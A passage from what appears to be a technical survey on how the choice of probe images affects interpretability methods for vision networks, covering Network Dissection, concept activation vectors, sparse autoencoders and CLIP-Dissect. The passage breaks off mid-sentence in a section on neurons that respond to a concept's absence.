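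Differences in vocabulary weaken the check further. ADE20k labels buses, aeroplanes and trains "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", while Pascal labels them "bus", "airplane" and "train". In 18 of the 69 cases, one of these three Pascal labels scores zero on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k has no label with that name. Some of these neurons may respond to the same vehicles in both collections. Neuron 309, for example, has the label "washer" on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.109, and "bus" on Pascal. Its score for "autobus" on ADE20k could be as high as 0.109 without changing the label.

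A neuron might also respond to a property that neither collection has a label for. Bau and colleagues report a neuron that their method labelled "crosswalk" but a person described as responding to horizontal lines. They caution that a neuron will score poorly if its concept is missing from the labels. Neuron 384, the washer and bicycle neuron, might respond to circles, since washing machines often have round doors and bicycles have wheels. This is a guess, but labels for objects and their parts could not directly reveal such a pattern.

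The labels are also fairly weak matches. If the labeled objects covered the same total area as the marked regions, an IoU of 0.069 would mean that pool tables filled only 13% of the marked area, and neuron 239's score of 0.171 for horses would mean that horses filled 29%. In both collections, much of what activates the neuron would then be something other than the labeled object.

Neurons in image networks are still less arbitrary than BERT's embedding coordinates, which were no easier to interpret than random directions. Bau and colleagues tested this on a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. When they replaced the neurons with random perpendicular directions, which preserve all the information in the layer, their method detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. The individual neurons therefore matched labelled concepts much better than random directions did, but a label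 may describe only the part of a neuron's behaviour that one image collection brings out.

### Concept activation vectors that barely overlap

The third method looks for a direction instead of a neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect a set of images that show a concept and a set of random images, then train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. To measure how much the concept matters for a class, they report the share of the class's images for which a small step along the vector would raise the class's score. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so they repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent.

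Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors themselves for 32 concepts with base rates above 1%. They measured each vector's AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC averaged 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their mean cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.078 according to the paper's text, while the 32 published values average about 0.087. Two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so the similarity is probably real but very small. The highest value was 0.267, for ceilings, and the lowest was −0.024, for rocks.

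Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different distributions are responsible, citing base rates such as those for dogs. But a concept's own base rate can't be the whole explanation. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k's images and 13.5% of Pascal's, yet the cosine between the two chair directions is only 0.034. Also, if a logistic regression describes the data correctly, changing only the share of images that contain the concept changes its constant term but not its direction. What else the images contain and how the concept looks in them probably matter more.

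The two vectors may still represent the same concept, because a linear classifier can change direction even when the concept's effect on the network stays the same. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between these unrelated variations is 0.9 in one collection and −0.9 in the other.

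The best linear classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel the unrelated variation in the first. If the variation is normally distributed, the best directions are

v₁ = (1, −0.9) and v₂ = (1, 0.9)

and their cosine is

(1 − 0.81) / (1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.10.

Each vector has an AUC of about 95% on its own collection, yet the cosine between the two vectors is close to the value that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Each vector's AUC falls to about 65% on the other collection, because there the correction adds to the unrelated variation. The concept's direction is (1, 0) in both collections. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for images without the concept from the average for images with it, would recover that direction both times.

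Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found this kind of gap in real networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and measured each concept's true direction by comparing activations with and without it. Across every convolutional layer of one network and three datasets, classifier vectors separated the images better, but differences between average activations were closer to the true direction.

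The two vectors could also represent different mixtures of concepts. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts on another ResNet, using images from Broden, a larger labelled collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal images. For each concept, such as "horse", they gathered 50 images without horses that the classifier had wrongly labelled as horses. They trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses, then tested it on images of real horses. Although their training images never contained the concept, these second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of vector had a mean cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for sink and toilet.

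Much of a concept vector's accuracy can therefore come from whatever usually surrounds the concept. For example, the ordinary vector for cars seemed to respond to roads and vegetation. If cars have different surroundings in ADE20k and Pascal, the two car vectors would differ in what they represent as well as in direction. Subtracting averages doesn't solve this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, the result is a mixture of concepts whenever the labels are correlated with something else.

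Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that classifier vectors and differences of averages were very similar in their experiment, so the cancelling effect in the two-coordinate example isn't always large. They used only 100 training images per concept and many more dimensions than images, which gives a classifier less information about which variation to cancel. By contrast, Ramaswamy and colleagues used thousands of training images and 512 dimensions.

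Concept vectors also depend on the images chosen to represent the concept's absence. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a skin cancer classifier and changed only these comparison images. When they used images that doctors had labelled as lacking a feature, the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar pairs. This pattern did not appear with random images. Moving from ADE20k to Pascal changes both the comparison images and the examples of the concept, so either could have changed the vectors' directions.

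Larger samples from the same two collections would probably not make the vectors match. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N as the number N of random comparison images grows. The vector approaches a fixed limit that depends on where the images come from. Their proof keeps the concept examples fixed, so it doesn't cover the noise from having few of them. Choosing better concept examples may help more. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, report robust and accurate vectors when they choose examples using databases that link a concept such as "house" to narrower ones such as "cottage".

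The low cosines therefore don't establish that ADE20k and Pascal reveal different concepts. Training two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is noise, and comparing differences of averages across the collections would help show how much comes from the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues report neither comparison. For some purposes the cause matters little, since removing the "rock" direction learned on ADE20k will leave the one learned on Pascal almost untouched either way.

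### The part played by the labels

Some of the disagreement could arise only with labelled data. One example is the mismatch between "bus" and "autobus". Another is that Network Dissection can give a neuron only the labels in its dataset, a restriction *CoSy* (2024) also points out. Vocabulary matching with CLIP avoids the naming mismatch by using the same word list for every image collection.

Label-free methods also depend on strong activations. Network Dissection examines the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations in the probe dataset, and a list of top-activating inputs is an even smaller selection of the same kind. Co-occurring concepts also affect label-free methods, since a factorisation can merge them even without labels.

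The low cosines are harder to generalise to factorisations, which have no labelled groups to separate and so wouldn't turn a direction in the way a classifier does. Their directions can still change with the data, as the PCA example with two base rates showed, but this experiment doesn't measure how much. Experiments that name neurons without annotations give more direct evidence.

### Matching the probe dataset to the training data

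Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the training data. They also conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset. (Their other advice includes avoiding concepts that are harder to learn than the classes they explain.)

To estimate how well each collection matches Places365, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's final layer and retrained it on that collection to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier retrained on a collection that matched its training data. They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network an explanation can capture. But the original final layer would reproduce every prediction, so the shortfall shows only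 that the collection doesn't contain enough suitable images to recover that layer. Pascal is about half the size of ADE20k, which may account for part of its lower score.

The recommendation is sensible for describing what a network usually does. ADE20k is the closer match by this measure, and it gives the more natural explanation of the hockey arena. But that isn't strong evidence that its explanations are more accurate, because a picture of a hockey arena usually contains an ice rink whatever the network responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested each method on a single classifier, and didn't check whether explanations become more accurate as the match improves. They had little choice of data, since few large collections have concept labels. Label-free methods avoid this problem because they can use any images.

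Researchers can't match a probe dataset to the training data if they don't know what those data are, as is often the case when outsiders study commercial models. Even a good match may not show what a neuron represents, since probe datasets from BERT's own training sources led to conflicting interpretations.

A probe dataset that closely matches the training data can also miss behaviour that appears only on other inputs. On ADE20k, neuron 239 looks like a weak detector of pool tables, and its score for horses is 0.011. Its response to horses is clear only on Pascal, which matches the training data less well. Someone who followed the recommendation and probed only with ADE20k would not know about this response when using the classifier on photographs of farms. To find such responses, a researcher also needs images like those the network will be used on, and some that are unlike its training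 data.

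## Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes they explain

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who compared explanations from ADE20k and Pascal, also found that the concepts in common use were mostly harder to learn than the classes they explain. Yet if a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, it must be able to detect beds, so it seems that "bed" should be at least as easy to learn as "bedroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and regard learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

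### Putting concepts and classes on one scale

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran labelled images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled mostly by object, and recorded the activations of the layer before the output. For each concept with more than ten example images, they trained a logistic regression to predict the concept from these activations. The concepts came from Broden and CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for the colour, shape and pattern of the birds' parts. They did not train new classifiers for the classes, because existing networks already predicted them.

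Average precision is a common score for such classifiers. It sorts the images by the classifier's output and calculates, at each image that really contains the concept, what share of the images up to that point also contain it. The average of these shares is the score. Its weakness is that it depends on how common the concept is. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, write precision as

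precision = R·Nⱼ / (R·Nⱼ + F)

where Nⱼ is the number of true examples of class j, R is the share of them that the classifier has found, and F is the number of false alarms. They replace Nⱼ with a constant N that is the same for every class:

normalised precision = R·N / (R·N + F)

Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the images that contain a concept and raises a false alarm on 100 of the 10,000 images that don't. If 1,000 images contain the concept, its precision is 800/900, or 89%. If only 50 do, its precision falls to 40/140, or 29%, even though it distinguishes the images equally well. Ramaswamy and colleagues set the base rate to 1 in 365 when they compared Broden concepts with the 365 scene classes of Places365. At that rate, N, the assumed number of images with the concept, would be about 27.5, and the normalised precision would be 18% in both cases.

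The correction can reverse a ranking. One object detector that Hoiem and colleagues studied had an average precision of 0.200 for people and 0.191 for dining tables, on test images that contained 4,528 people and 206 tables. After normalisation, people scored 0.073 and tables 0.318.

On this scale, the median Broden concept scored 7.6% and the median Places365 class 37.5%. For CUB, with the base rate set to 1 in 200, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. The concept scores are low partly because the scale is strict. Random guessing would score about 0.3% in the Broden and Places365 comparison and 0.5% in the CUB comparison, so the median concept scored about 28 times chance for Broden and about 5 times chance for CUB.

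### Bathrooms, art galleries and water parks

To check whether classes are explained by the few concepts that are easier to learn than they are, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a method that breaks down a network's prediction into a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder. They examined the five concepts with the largest weights for each of ten randomly chosen scene classes. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself, and 36 of the 50 concepts were harder overall. For two classes, including bathroom, all five concepts were harder.

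| Scene class | Score of the class | Concepts easier than the class | Concepts harder than the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Indoor store | 20.4 | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
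| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9 | ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

The bathroom example fits the paper's argument well, because a network that can barely detect screen doors seems unlikely to identify bathrooms mainly from them. The toilet is a less clear case, since it falls short by only 3.4 points and the paper gives no margin of error.

The other rows show the effect of applying the recommendation. The explanation for "art gallery" would lose paintings and sculptures and keep only the binder. The explanation for "indoor store" would keep only shanties, and the one for "water park" would lose the swimming pool. At least in these cases, learnability seems to be a poor guide to which concepts belong in the explanation.

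### Whether a correct explanation needs learnable concepts

The scores depend on the probe dataset as well as the network. Normalisation removes the effect of base rates on the scoring, but the logistic regression still has very little to learn from when a concept has only a dozen example images, and the concept's score will have a large sampling error. Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. If annotators overlook half the cups in a collection, a classifier that finds them all will appear to produce many false positives.

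The comparison also favored the classes, because their scores come from networks in which every layer was trained to predict them, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference. A fairer comparison would train linear classifiers for both classes and concepts on the same activations, with equal numbers of examples. They don't report one, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 7.6% and 37.5% would remain.

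Even with perfect data, a class can be easier to recognise than any of the concepts a network uses to recognise it, because the network can combine several weak clues. Suppose a network computes a noisy score for each of five objects, and an object's presence raises its score by one standard deviation of the noise. Bathrooms are rare and contain all five objects, while any other image contains each object with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A classifier for toilets, one of the five objects, gains almost nothing from the other four scores and reaches an AUC of about 76%. The sum of the five scores separates bathrooms from other images with an AUC of about 92%. All five concepts are therefore harder to learn than the class, even though it is correct to explain that the network recognises bathrooms by these five objects.

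A linear classifier can also miss a concept that the network has used. Suppose four bird species lie at the corners of a square in the last layer's activations, and the species at two opposite corners have striped wings. A straight line can separate any one species from the rest, but no line can separate the striped birds from the plain ones. An earlier layer may have used stripes to tell the species apart, but the network can classify them without keeping stripes linearly separable in the last layer.

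The recommendation is easier to defend for linear explanations. If an explanation treats a class score as a weighted sum of concept scores from a particular layer, those concepts should be linearly recoverable from that layer. But each concept only has to be recoverable well enough to contribute to the sum, which is a weaker condition than being easier to learn than the class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a learnable concept can still be a wrong explanation. The concept "shanties" scores 72.5, but it seems unlikely that the network uses shanties to recognize shops. A classifier can score well largely by detecting a concept's usual surroundings, as seemed to happen with the "horse" classifiers in the previous section.

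A more direct check is whether the concepts can reproduce the network's output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) multiply the amount of each concept in an image by its stated importance, add the results for each class, and compare these sums with the network's class scores. This needs no concept labels. They tested seven label-free methods on a ResNet-50 object classifier, with five concepts per class. Their main error measure is half the total difference between the two sets of class probabilities, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1. An SAE had the lowest error, 0.195. CRAFT, which uses non-negative matrix factorisation, scored 0.878, hardly better than the 0.883 for random concepts with random importances, even though its top-ranked class matched the network's for 90.6% of images.

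Kumar and Ahuja attribute some of these failures to the probe data. Most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, so the resulting concept directions can describe images of other classes badly. Their check covers only the final layer, and it tests the concepts' directions and importances but not their names, so an explanation could pass with every concept mislabelled.

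### Separating a concept without labels

A label-free method has no examples marked "toilet" to learn from, so learnability in the sense of Ramaswamy and colleagues becomes relevant only when someone checks the results. The comparable difficulty for the method is separating toilets from everything else in the activations it receives. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) formally defines the ideal case, in which an SAE's latents match the true concepts exactly, apart from their order and some unused entries.

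Finding concepts without labels is harder than learning them from labels. A linear classifier can find a direction for toilets if labels mark which images to separate. A label-free method has to rely on how concepts vary across the data, so it can merge two concepts that always occur together. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) starts from the similar observation that people learn concepts by comparing diverse classes of things.

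In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared linear classifiers with several kinds of SAE on the CUB birds. They trained both on the same CLIP image vectors, then looked for the SAE latents that best matched each of 312 labelled attributes. Even when they combined up to three latents per attribute, every SAE scored well below the linear classifiers. The vectors therefore contained information about the attributes that the SAEs had only partly isolated. Matches were better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, which Klotz and colleagues put down to its smaller set of more distinct concepts, such as "umbrella" and "car".

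Some of the matches were probably just correlations. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. For one common type of SAE, matches to the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The edits aren't perfect, and in a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

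Which concepts can be separated also depends on the method. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) fitted several methods to ImageNet activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They then tested how many of 151 ADE20K classes each method could detect with a single cluster, direction or latent, at an average precision of at least 0.3. K-means covered 2.6% of the classes, PCA and a variant of non-negative factorisation 7.9% each, a standard SAE 26.4%, and an improved SAE 57.6%. PCA's best direction for "toilet" had no obvious meaning, while the SAE had a clear toilet latent. The network and images were the same, so someone who used only PCA might have wrongly concluded that the network had no concept of a toilet.

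The SAEs had more chances to match a class than PCA did, with 16,384 latents against at most 1,024 directions. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs match labels better as the dictionary grows. But k-means did worst despite having 16,384 clusters, so the number of candidates can't fully explain the results.

### How recovery varies with the base rate

Beattie and colleagues also trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and checked them against ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered more of the images had latents with higher average precision. The researchers suggest that scientists looking for rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or better methods. However, they used ordinary average precision, which favours common concepts even when the detector is equally good, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Large parts may also be easier to detect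 for reasons unrelated to frequency.

Artificial activations avoid these problems, since the researcher knows every concept and controls how often it occurs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random concept directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Every concept had a base rate of 0.625% in one version, while in the other the concepts differed only in their base rates, which ranged from about 6% to about 3 in a million.

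The TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9% of the concepts when their base rates were equal and 43% when they were unequal. In the unequal case, the concepts it missed were overwhelmingly the rare ones. Since the concepts differed systematically only in frequency, this is good evidence that the base rate itself affects what an SAE finds. The comparison does not measure how much a larger dictionary or more data would help.

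The other three types of SAE recovered almost nothing when the base rates were equal (one found 3 concepts out of 3,200) and 7% to 9% when they were unequal, so having some very common concepts helped them. The test is also demanding because, with 20 concepts active in 100 dimensions, interference from the others is almost half as strong as a typical concept. In the unequal version, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would not have noticed the difference between recovering 43% of the concepts and recovering 7%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found a type of SAE that improved its reconstructions of artificial activations without learning the true concepts.

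Changing the training procedure can recover more of the rare concepts from the same kind of data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 known concepts into five equal groups by frequency. For each group, it reports the share of concepts whose direction the SAE found and how accurately the matching latents signalled when their concepts were present. Standard techniques for reviving unused latents improved recovery even among the rarest concepts, and a new method, BeFOND, did better than these techniques on both measures in all five groups. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the breakdown by frequency comes from a single training run per method and the methods aimed for different numbers of active latents.

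## An ImageNet network's neurons named with four image sets

When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched image collections, the concept labels changed too. CLIP-Dissect, the vocabulary-matching method from the first section, does not need labeled images, so a researcher can change the images and keep everything else the same. Oikarinen and Weng did this with four image sets and checked the results on neurons whose correct names they already knew.

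### From image–word similarities to a name

CLIP-Dissect stores CLIP's scores in a matrix with a row for each probe image and a column for each word. Each entry is the dot product of the image's vector and the word's vector, so this step doesn't use the network under study. CLIP-Dissect then uses a scoring rule to compare a neuron's activations on the images with each column, and labels the neuron with the best-scoring word.

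The researcher can choose the words and the images separately because only CLIP connects them. Adding a concept takes one new line in a text file, whereas Network Dissection requires outlining the concept in every image.

The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. The rule that Oikarinen and Weng prefer, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each image x, it converts CLIP's similarities into probabilities p(t|x) that add up to 1 over the word list. The fit of word t to the neuron is

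F(t) = the product, over the 100 images, of 1 − w + w·p(t|x)

where w is the assumed chance that the image really shows the neuron's concept. It falls evenly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Because w is below 1, a single odd image can't rule a word out. The score is then

score(t) = log F(t) − log(average of F(t) over the layer's neurons)

and the subtraction removes the advantage of words that suit almost any picture.

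With 20,000 words, the average probability is 1/20,000, far below 1 − w. For probabilities this small, the logarithm of each factor is approximately a constant plus p(t|x) · w/(1 − w). The score is roughly a weighted sum of the word's probabilities on this neuron's images, minus the average of that sum across the layer. The weights, w/(1 − w), range from 499 for the top image to 32 for the hundredth. A word can get the highest score with tiny probabilities, as long as they are higher than usual for that word. Oikarinen and Weng call a neuron interpretable if its best score is above 0.16. By this approximation, a word with a usual probability of 1/20,000 reaches that score when its probability on the neuron's images is only about a third higher.

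### Accuracy on neurons with known names

The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes. Training pushes each neuron to respond to its own class, so the class name serves as the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng first used the class names as the word list and counted exact matches. They then used the 20,000 most common English words, which often don't include the exact name, and compared each label's meaning with the class name's using a language model's sentence vectors. Identical texts score 1 on this measure.

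CIFAR-100, the only new collection here, contains small images in 100 categories. The sizes of the ImageNet and Broden sets come from *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which used both.

| Probe images | Number of images | Accuracy with class names | Closeness in meaning with 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (training set) | 50,000 | 46.2% | 0.366 |
| Broden | 63,305 | 70.5% | 0.395 |
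| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 95.0% | 0.526 |
| ImageNet and Broden together | 113,305 | 95.4% | 0.523 |

The same network gets 950 correct names with one set of images and 462 with another. Labels chosen from 20,000 words also get worse, although the scores for CIFAR-100 and Broden are much closer on that measure. Even with CIFAR-100, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than Network Dissection (0.295) and the captioning method MILAN (0.279). Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because Broden's labels don't include the ImageNet class names.

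The word list matters at least as much as the images. With ImageNet images, closeness in meaning rose from 0.416 with a list of 3,000 words to 0.526 with 20,000 words and 0.975 with the class names.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that CLIP-Dissect works better with probe sets that are larger, more similar to the training data, or both. Their results give little support to the idea that size matters. CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet validation set are equally large, and Broden is larger than either. Adding Broden to ImageNet more than doubles the number of images but yields only four more correct names out of 1,000. (These are results for fixed sets of images, whereas Yan and colleagues redrew the images at random, as the next section describes.)

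Image resolution is harder to rule out as an explanation. CIFAR-100 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while ResNet-50 normally receives 224 by 224. Enlarging them makes them blurry, which could confuse both ResNet-50 and CLIP. Repeating the test with ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 would show how much this matters, but Oikarinen and Weng don't report doing so. Resolution is less likely to explain why Broden, which consists largely of ordinary photographs, falls 24.5 points short of ImageNet.

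The content of the images is therefore the most likely reason for much of the difference. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs of every class, so a neuron's top 100 images can include every photograph of its own class. CLIP then only has to recognise a class from pictures of it. The 95% accuracy applies to cases where the probe dataset contains every concept and the word list contains every correct name.

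### Dog breeds named without pictures of dogs

According to Oikarinen and Weng, the CIFAR-100 images include no dogs or birds. Even so, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons. It correctly named the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is the main evidence that a method can identify a concept that is missing from its probe dataset.

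Luck can't explain these results. Someone who knew that all 118 neurons responded to dogs and guessed a breed for each at random would get about one right, and the same is true of the birds. The method did almost as well on birds (37%) as on dogs (39%), even though CIFAR-100 includes wolves and foxes, which might help with dogs.

The counts probably come from the test with class names, since the other list contains only single words and could not produce "little blue heron". If so, the method named 38% of the dog and bird neurons correctly and 48% of all the others. Many of those other classes must also be missing from CIFAR-100, which has only 100 categories. So much of the 46.2% accuracy likely comes from concepts that the images don't show.

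The heron neuron illustrates how this is possible. No CIFAR-100 image shows a heron, but some resemble one more than others do, perhaps because they show a long, curved neck or a pale shape against water. These images activate the neuron most. CLIP has learned what herons look like from its own training data, so it may give "heron" a slightly higher probability than usual on the same images. One such increase would mean little, but the score adds up 100 of them and compares the total with the word's average for other neurons. The neuron determines only which 100 images are used and in what order, and the rest of the information comes from CLIP's graded estimates of how well each word fits them.

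The gains from switching to SoftWPMI also fit this explanation. An earlier version of the scoring rule used 28 images and treated all of them as certain examples of the concept. SoftWPMI uses more images and tolerates mismatches, which should help most when none of the images shows the concept. The switch raised accuracy from 87.0% to 95.0% with ImageNet images and from 23.8% to 46.2% with CIFAR-100. Other settings changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

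Methods based on overlap scores or captions can't use these weak resemblances. In Network Dissection, a concept that isn't outlined in any probe image always has an intersection over union of zero. A person who captions pictures of dolphins will describe dolphins, and a model trained on such captions will probably do the same.

The task was easier than finding an unknown concept, though, because the list of class names always contained the right answer. It also left out "dolphin", which is not an ImageNet class but would be a strong candidate for the heron neuron's label in a list of common English words. This may be one reason why the CIFAR-100 labels were much less accurate in meaning with the 20,000 words.

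The researcher also gave CLIP-Dissect the neuron to name. A factorisation such as PCA or an SAE has to find the direction first, and a heron direction that varies only slightly across pictures of dolphins would contribute little to its objective. A concept's absence from the probe dataset therefore remains a serious obstacle to discovering it, even if it is a smaller obstacle to naming it. A cleaner test of naming would remove the dogs from the ImageNet images and change nothing else.

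### Hidden neurons and CLIP's own training data

Hidden-layer neurons have no class names to check the labels against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to judge the labels. Two raters compared the label of each of 500 neurons with the ten images that activated it most, and judged about 65.5% of the labels a good match. In a larger crowdsourced study, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

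All of these labels came from ImageNet and Broden together, so the ratings don't show how hidden neurons' labels change with the images. This kind of rating also couldn't confirm a correct label for a concept missing from the images. Even if a neuron did detect herons, a rater who saw the label "heron" above ten pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs would mark it as wrong.

The known failures suggest that hidden neurons are also harder to name. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes, and missed another's response to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng also found that, for some of the most interpretable neurons, the labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. In a set of 113,305 images, the top 0.1% is about 113, roughly the number the score uses.

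The scores are hard to compare across probe datasets. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that the scores depend on both the word list and the images, so the cutoff of 0.16 may not suit a new dataset. They instead used each layer's average score as its cutoff, which keeps the number of labelled neurons similar but can hide differences in how interpretable the layers are.

CLIP's training data also affect the result. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on specialised images, such as those used in astronomy. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced CLIP with a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. Many of the resulting labels made medical sense, but others named things that no single mammogram can show. One neuron's top five labels included "stable calcification", which a radiologist can only establish by comparing images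 taken at different times. Another neuron's labels included "peri-implant fluid", which is not visible on mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the model matched only the keywords "calcification" and "implant".

Naming concepts that the images don't show is therefore also a source of error. The class name confirms the heron neuron's label, but a hidden neuron in a medical network has no class name to check against, so a correct label for an absent concept and a mistaken one can look the same.

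The implant neuron also shows the effect of a small probe dataset. Salahuddin and colleagues examined it with 84 mammograms, half of which showed implants, and four of its top five images showed one. Five images drawn at random from this set would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time, so the top images alone are weak evidence. Because there were only 84 images, the score used all of them for every neuron, so only the order of the images could distinguish one neuron from another.

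### Probe images chosen to suit the network

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a ResNet-50 trained to identify the bird species in CUB to show what can happen when the probe images have little to do with a network's task. They label each neuron with up to three concepts joined by "and", "or" and "and not", choosing the combination whose regions in the images best overlap the neuron's active regions.

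With ADE20k as the probe dataset, the labels included "pool table" and "car". With bird photographs, they included species and colours. One hundred participants rated the labels on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Probe images | Do the concepts appear where the neuron is active? | Are the concepts relevant to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20k | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| CUB birds | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The labels matched the active regions almost equally well in both cases, so checking a label against the images that produced it would not have revealed the problem. La Rosa and Gilpin call the ADE20k labels hallucinations. The neurons may really respond to pool tables, but that explains little about how the network recognises birds.

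The source of the concept outlines also differed between the image sets. People drew the outlines used for the ADE20k labels, while a segmentation model outlined the concepts in the bird photographs from a word list the researchers had refined for birds. La Rosa and Gilpin also probed a scene classifier with six more collections, but they report how well the labels fit each collection, not whether the neurons kept the same labels.

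*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) generates its probe images instead. It starts with ImageNet class names, some of which strongly activate the neuron. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model uses the scores to make its next proposal, and the process repeats ten times. One neuron's initial labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but the search found a concept that activated it more strongly, "weightlifting". For a quarter of the neurons on average, the winning label was not in the starting list.

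Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect on 100 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. Their main test generates pictures of each label and measures how well the neuron's activation separates them from other images. LINE's labels had an AUC of 0.97, against 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. Since LINE and the test used the same image generator, the researchers also measured how well each label predicted the neuron's activations on existing images. LINE did better again, with a correlation of 0.081 against 0.033, but neither method's labels predicted much of the neurons' behaviour across a whole dataset.

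Methods that generate images still depend on their starting point. LINE failed to find a feature for graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting labels. The image generator also has to be able to draw the concept, which may be a problem for medical or satellite images.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

In all of these methods, the researcher looks for what makes a neuron more active. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that make a neuron less active. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept and something else that keeps the activation high when the concept is missing.

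For example, features of Border Collies activate one channel in a ResNet-50, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. The channel's top-activating images show only the Border Collies. CLIP-Dissect would also miss the suppression, because its score uses only the top 100 images.

To measure the effect, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet validation images that most activated each channel in the network's last hidden layer. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image and measured the average activation again:

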